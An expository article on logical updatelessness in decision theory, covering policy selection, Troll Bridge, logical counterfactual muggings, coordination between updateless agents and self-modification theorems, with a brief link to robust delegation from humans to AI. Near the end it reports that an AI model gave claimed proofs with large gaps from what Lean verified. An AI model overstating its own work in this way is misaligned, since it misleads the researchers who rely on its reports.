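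Agent Simulates Predictor works in a similar way. If the predictor has time to run the inductor to some stage between f(n) and n, it can reproduce the early calculation that picks the agent's policy, though not everything the agent will later know. The early market's prices reflect the fact that the predictor will respond to the policy, so they favour taking one box. Later the agent can work out exactly what the predictor did, but by then its policy is settled. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take one box, the agent can do slightly better by taking one box with a probability just over 95%.

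How much credit this deserves depends on whether an agent should cooperate with a weak predictor. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Kosoy was not convinced that the purely logical version is a fair test. She had once joked about a "predictor" that is a single line of code that always defects, with a comment saying that it defects only because it knows you will. Demski granted that some predictors are so weak that the agent should ignore them.

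Demski judged policy selection "certainly" better than AvDT for the problems AvDT was meant to solve, because it behaves updatelessly without an arbitrary sequence. His results still hold only as n grows, so the guarantee still involves a sequence, but the agent does not use it when deciding. Policy selection also does not need LC, since it uses ordinary conditional expectations and can treat the choice of policy as open because the early market has so little information. He now doubted that there was one correct theory of counterfactuals. He instead saw a series of views of the same problem from different levels of computing power, some of which happened to have most of the properties one would want.

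### What the replacement costs

Demski nonetheless called the method "just a dirty trick", mainly because of f. The early stage must come late enough for the market's prices to be sensible, but early enough that they do not yet reflect the fact about which the agent should be updateless. He had no principled way to find one. If f(n) is so late that the prices already reflect the digit, the agent refuses to pay. A slower f lets the agent pay over digits that are easier to compute, but it means that the policy is chosen using a cruder market, and it delays good behaviour. In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski described the same difficulty in the mugging, where the agent should be ignorant enough to pay, but not so ignorant of the problem's structure that it does something random.

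In some problems there may be no right stage. Demski imagined a creator who wants an agent to plant flowers and runs its code only after checking that it will. Planting is a nuisance to the agent, but it would rather plant than never exist. If the agent chooses using an early market that leaves its existence uncertain, it plants. But a designer might reasonably give the inductor axioms about the agent, or data from the agent's senses, that immediately imply the agent exists. The early market then gives the agent no reason to plant.

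One commenter suggested adding another level, so that stage f(f(n)) would choose how stage f(n) chooses. A later commenter replied that the trade-off would remain, because each extra level protects against learning too much too soon but gives more power to a stage that knows very little. In 2019, Demski observed that choosing f is worse than a game of naming the largest number, where a bigger choice is always better, because an f that grows too slowly does harm.

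Another drawback is that the agent locks in its policy. Demski thought one could probably prove that the policy would not replace itself with another that runs about as fast, because it could look up the inductor's prediction of the other policy's action and take that action itself. But this depends on the early market having picked a policy clever enough to do so. He wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still be reflectively stable, and he did not expect policy selection to yield one.

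### Troll Bridge

Demski also found a problem that no choice of f seemed to solve. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying where it is. But if it crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. For policy selection, the dumb reason is that the agent is exploring. The agent learns to stay where it is, even though it could cross safely whenever it is not exploring and crossing would be the best policy.

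The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic about systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that crossing yields −10. In outline, the agent reasons as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10, and the early market has seen it.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. The market respects the proof, so it values crossing at about −10 and staying at 0. The agent can then be crossing only because it is exploring.
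3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
4. So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove outright that crossing yields −10.

From then on the agent crosses only when it explores, and each time the bridge blows up, which seems to confirm the proof. A slower f only postpones this, because the early market will eventually reflect the proof as long as f keeps growing. The agent stops crossing because it is certain of the explosion, not because it is too cautious about a risk. *Troll Bridge* (2019), Demski's fuller account, explains that the argument still works if the explosion loses the agent only 0.000001. An agent that decides directly from a logical inductor's prices may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 in every round, and then find the proof and stop.

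Demski, who credited the results to Sam Eisenstat, gave only a proof sketch for policy selection in 2017 and said he had not checked it in detail. A commenter doubted it, asking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money was determined to cross. Demski replied that if the inductor becomes certain of a statement as soon as it has a proof, this trader would lose its money when the proof appeared. He thought slower versions of the inductor would probably behave the same way, but agreed that somebody should check.

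AvDT has no exploration step for this troll to punish. If LC's output implied that crossing was safe, an AvDT agent with "always cross" on its list would cross, but only because LC had again supplied the answer. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski described a view on which the search for a correct procedure like LC had been a mistake. On this view, many different counterfactual beliefs can be reasonable, as many different probabilities can, and theory should specify only what makes them coherent. An agent may then believe that the bridge would hold. Demski no longer considered Troll Bridge especially difficult.

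## Whether logical updatelessness is attainable or desirable

Policy selection uses a crude early market to choose a program that a much better informed market will run. Shortly before Demski described it, Garrabrant argued in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (October 2017) that a logically updateless agent has to hand over control in roughly this way, and that this handover is what makes the problem hard.

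In the simple models where updatelessness works, the agent already knows all of mathematics and learns only from observation. It is as capable at the start as it will ever be, so it can choose a complete policy that its later selves can follow without thinking. An agent that is still learning mathematics becomes more capable than the self that chose the policy. The early self cannot work out a response to every mathematical fact it might discover, so it has to choose a complicated program to run later, in effect deferring to a more powerful agent that it does not understand.

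Garrabrant used the term robust delegation for the general problem of a limited agent directing a more powerful one. In most applications, the limited agent is a human and the powerful one is an AI. Related problems include building an AI that accepts correction and teaching an AI human values. A reflectively stable agent needs a single centre of control throughout its life. This centre must be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the later agent must keep serving it after becoming far more capable. If Garrabrant is right, the difficulty of choosing f in policy selection is more than a technical detail, because f determines how weak the controlling agent is.

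### Worlds with false mathematics

Another doubt, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, is whether the logical mugging is a well-defined problem. When the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. No consistent world contains that even digit, so Omega has to tamper with the agent's calculations.

It is hard to falsify only one digit for a logical inductor, because its traders compute digits in many ways, including standard algorithms, random sampling, encrypted calculations and programs that check their own work for errors. To make them all return the wrong digit, Omega would have to falsify more and more of the mathematics they use, until it had changed all of it.

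If Omega alters only the obvious calculations, its prediction depends on how the agent computes the digit. Suppose the digit is odd, and two agents follow the same rule. If asked for money, they check the digit, agree to pay if they find it is odd, and refuse if they find it is even. They agree when it is odd because they conclude that the request is only part of Omega's hypothetical, so paying costs them nothing. One agent computes the digit by a method that Omega overlooks, so in the hypothetical it still finds an odd digit and pays, and Omega gives it $10,000. Omega alters the other agent's method, so that agent finds an even digit, refuses and gets nothing. The problem is therefore unfair as a test of how well an agent decides, because Omega is rewarding a way of calculating.

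Commenters had two replies. The first was that the mugging is about digits the agent cannot compute in advance, so an agent that can recognise a false digit faces an easier problem. The second is stronger, because it sets up the mugging without any false mathematics. Suppose that at first nobody can learn anything about the parity of some digit, and that later everybody can compute it. At the start, Omega estimates the probability p that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. Later, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability p if the digit is even, and asks for the $1 if it is odd. An agent that Omega confidently expects to pay gets an average of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, while one that Omega expects to refuse gets nothing.

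In this version, Omega only has to predict before it knows the digit. The same situation arises whenever someone decides how to treat an agent before doing a calculation that the agent will later do. The objection that false mathematics makes no sense therefore doesn't resolve the problem.

### When it pays to look

The same doubt led to a more useful result about how much an agent should learn before it fixes its policy. Suppose Omega will run a mugging on a random bit. If the bit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If the bit is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid on 0. Beforehand, the agent may look at a second, fair bit that matches the first 75% of the time.

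An agent that always pays earns 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. Suppose instead that it looks at the second bit and resolves to pay only if that bit is 1. When the bit is 1, it earns an average of 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. When the bit is 0, it earns nothing, which is better than the $0.25 it would lose on average if it were willing to pay. Overall it averages $0.625, so looking is worthwhile.

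This holds only if Omega keeps the second bit's actual value when it imagines the agent's response. If Omega always imagines the second bit as 0, the agent that looks never gets the $2, because it always refuses in the hypothetical. It still pays $1 whenever the second bit is 1 and the first is 0, which happens one time in eight, so it loses 12.5 cents on average and should have settled on paying before it looked.

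Demski and colleagues made the same point in 2025 with a coin of unknown bias. Omega shows the agent some practice tosses, then asks for $10 if the coin lands heads, or gives $100 on tails to an agent that would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and refuse if the chance of heads is above 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

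An agent should therefore update on whatever the predictor holds fixed, and choose its policy in advance only for the rest. In a coin-flip problem, the description specifies what the predictor holds fixed, but a mathematical fact bears on many others, and nobody has a general way to determine which of those stay fixed in the predictor's hypothetical.

### Updateless agents facing each other

Demski raised a separate objection to updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). He had thought of UDT as the ideal and other theories as stopgaps, but now suspected that it was "wrong in spirit" and not just in detail. His main concern was how several updateless agents could coordinate.

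An updateless agent has an advantage over an ordinary one. In chicken, it can settle on going straight, and an opponent who foresees this will swerve. One commenter reversed the example to show what an agent loses by updating on its own calculations. Suppose your opponent has enough computing power to simulate you and then picks its best response. You should go straight, because the opponent will predict this and swerve, losing to you because it is the better predictor.

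When both players are updateless, each wants to settle its policy first, so that the other has to respond. Each also wants to know how the other's behaviour depends on its own, but must work this out without first updating on what the other will do. Demski called this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The race leaves less time to choose a policy, which is harder to choose than a single action.

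Chicken has two stable outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other does not, and the drivers need a way to settle on the same one. In most accounts, they do so by learning what to expect from each other through repeated play, real or imagined. An agent that refuses to update on such experience has little basis for predicting the other driver. It can coordinate with its own possible selves because they share a prior, but two separate agents have no reason to start with the same prior.

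Learning does not guarantee a good result either. Under the folk theorem, once players treat a game as repeated, a very wide range of outcomes can be stable, including some that are bad for everyone. Demski claimed only that agents cannot solve the problem without some learning.

He found signs of learning even in agents that work purely by proof. FairBot, for example, cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. One can compute its behavior by treating the proof search as a series of rounds, in which FairBot cooperates until the other player first defects. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that FairBot's test is all or nothing, since it either finds a proof within its budget or does not. The survey presents logical induction as one way to give such agents probabilities for statements they have not settled,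 and says that nearly all possible designs for agents that can inspect each other are unexplored.

Demski still thought it worth being updateless about empirical facts, but wrote that being updateless about logical facts "doesn't seem to make sense". He was uncomfortable with treating the two so differently, and suggested that an agent might instead learn to behave updatelessly in problems where this helps.

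### The trade-off between learning and commitment

Martín Soto worked with Demski on a version of UDT for logical inductors. Soto later argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that the difficulty is a permanent trade-off. An agent benefits from information by letting its actions depend on it, but others can exploit that dependence if they can predict it. For example, a driver who plans to watch the other car and swerve if necessary lets the other driver control the outcome.

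Soto argued that letting an agent learn everything and then decide which facts to use only moves the problem. If that decision depends on the facts, others can exploit it as well, and if it doesn't, the agent has made it from its prior and is simply being updateless. There are endless intermediate designs between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and no rule picks the best of them for every prior.

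Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, since they respond to it in whatever way their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed that they can learn freely, but worried that the earlier self might choose badly when deciding what its later actions may depend on. For example, an agent that thinks for a few seconds about the game of chicken might commit to going straight because it fears that further thought would weaken its position, and if its opponent does the same, they crash.

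Soto doubted that high intelligence alone would let agents solve the problem, because the problem gets harder as the agents become more capable. A stronger Go player can beat a human more easily, for example, but not a copy of itself. He acknowledged that particular agents with particular priors might coordinate well in practice. His argument rules out a general solution, but it implies much less about how often agents will fail.

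A commenter proposed that the agent update on the results of its computations but not on its observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so races to commit early should subside. It still pays in the original counterfactual mugging, which uses a coin, but refuses when a digit of pi replaces the coin. The commenter expected such cases to be rare.

Soto replied that philosophers have long disputed whether one can sharply separate facts known by reasoning from facts known by observation. He added that even with an agreed boundary, some agents might still gain by committing before they calculate, so an agent that always updates on its calculations would be open to exploitation. He thought that muggings themselves would be rare but that bargaining often has the same structure.

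The commenter accepted some losses, and suggested that the agent could reduce them by committing itself in advance, for example by building another agent to act for it. An agent that needs to do this is not reflectively stable, which was Garrabrant's worry. The proposal is attractive if one mainly wants to avoid reckless commitments, but it gives up reflective stability, the property that made logical updatelessness seem necessary.

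Demski prefers a compromise called open-minded updatelessness. In a May 2026 summary of *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, he described it as letting the agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. Soto sees this as a way to find good partial commitments within the trade-off, but not as a way to remove the trade-off.

### Will an updateless agent stay updateless?

The main argument for updatelessness has always been that updateless agents would not want to change how they decide. According to Demski and colleagues, nobody had published a theorem showing this until 2025. They sketched several, for two versions of UDT. If p is the agent's prior and u is its utility, UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, the π that maximizes E_p[u | my policy is π]. UDT 1.0 considers one observation at a time. On seeing o, it takes the action a that maximizes E_p[u | I do a on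 seeing o].

If the world is fair, meaning that an agent's utility depends on what it does and not on how it came to do it, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it and yields the same utility. But this result tells us little about delegation, because the agent settles everything it will ever do in one enormous calculation, and its later selves have no thinking left to do.

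UDT 1.0 is closer to Garrabrant's problem, since the agent leaves later choices to later calculations. It can fail to coordinate with itself, however. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other press is red, it will press red. Such an agent might want to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. The theorem for UDT 1.0 has to assume that problems of this kind do not arise. It also assumes that a self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

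1. By a fairness assumption, forcing oneself to take some action later is worth the same as only appearing to do so, given that one would have taken that action anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best possible combination of a present action and a later one.
3. The agent expects to do at least this well by acting now and leaving the later choice to its own maximising, even though it does not know which action that will produce.
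4. It knows that its later self will in fact maximise in this way. An ordinary action now is therefore at least as good as the modification.

The theorem depends mainly on step 3, which Demski and colleagues compared to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A player with limited time to think does not know this, so the theorem assumes away much of the logical uncertainty that makes delegation difficult. The agent must also be able to reason accurately about its own expectations.

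Dropping these assumptions would require a form of UDT that works with logical induction. One missing piece is a reasonable prior, since a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The other is a suitable notion of observation. When an agent thinks for longer, its whole list of prices changes, and a policy would have to specify an action for each possible list. But a sentence describing the full list is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced so far.

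Sam Eisenstat devised a partial solution called Bayesian logical induction, which assigns probabilities to these very long sentences. Let P_n(φ) be the probability of a sentence φ at stage n, and let Q be the price list that the underlying inductor turns out to have at the next stage. Eisenstat's rules ensure that

P_{n+1}(φ) = P_n(φ | the next price list is Q).

Each change in the market's prices then counts as learning one new fact, the new prices. This provides the separation of prior and evidence that MIRI was looking for in 2017. But the rules still permit foolish priors. An inductor can satisfy them while being certain that its prices will never change, so that any change is something it considered impossible. The rules also don't specify how the agent should evaluate its possible actions. The version of UDT that Demski and Soto built in 2023 did not fill these gaps. Demski and colleagues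 described it as "not a very good one", and it did not lead to a theorem about self-modification. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for help with this research, mentions a limited result for agents based on logical induction, which he hoped to improve.

### Learning in place of perfect knowledge

An undated research note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken step 3. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, it prefers modifying itself by at most ε, because the rest of the proof does not magnify the error. The note then argues that the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

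For this, it uses bounded rational inductive agents, a model of learning that Demski helped develop. Such an agent faces a long series of decisions and considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and predicts a reward. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high rewards prove accurate. It need not know all of mathematics. For example, it learns to value a bet on digits it cannot predict at the bet's average payoff.

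Like AvDT, this model evaluates an agent over a sequence of problems, but the agent learns from rewards it has actually received and does not need LC to work out what other strategies would have earned. In the mugging, this means the agent can learn to pay if it has to choose between policies before it can predict the digit, because paying is then a bet worth about $4,950. If it chooses only after Omega has asked for the money, it finds that paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. The model therefore does not make the agent updateless about a digit it has already computed.

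One version of the note's result also assumes that what the agent does in one situation is independent of what it does in another. Without that assumption, the agent has to explore to reach the best outcome, which brings back the difficulties that Garrabrant and the Troll Bridge problem raised. The guarantee is also about an average over many rounds, so the agent may still want to modify itself in any particular round.

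### What Demski now defends

In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues for UDT against theories that always update, while leaving room for some updating. He thinks one should judge a decision theory by how well an agent that follows it does when placed in a problem. The test is fair only if the agent's beliefs match what actually happens to agents like it. He considers two ways to make this precise. One lets Omega ask what the agent would do on seeing something that never really happens. UDT then gets the best average results, and it pays in the ordinary mugging. The other requires the agent to know, when Omega consults it like this, that it might be in a hypothetical. This favours agents that update. Demski leans towards the first because it seems to cover more problems, but says he could come to see the two as equivalent.

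Demski's defence does not extend to logical updatelessness. UDT needs a prior, and the description of a decision problem does not supply one. Demski considers this a real drawback and asks about the prior, "which mathematical truths should it know?" He also accepts that an agent might reasonably refuse Omega because it cares only about the real world, whichever way the coin landed there. Whether to update would then depend partly on what the agent values.

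Demski has set the question aside in his current research. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile for applicants to the MATS research training programme, he has made perfecting decision theory a lower priority so that he can model something closer to what happens in leading AI laboratories. He now studies when one logical inductor, representing the progress of human science and philosophy, should trust another, representing the progress of AI. Both update in the ordinary way, so this is Garrabrant's delegation problem without the requirement of updatelessness.

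Demski described some of this work in *What Comes with Cheap Math* (2026). Over two months, he and Anson Berns developed many candidate results, mostly using the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 and the proof checker Lean. Several times they found large gaps between the AI's claimed proofs and what Lean had verified. Demski was still working through the arguments himself. He listed shortcomings of the model, including that it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and "ignores updatelessness".
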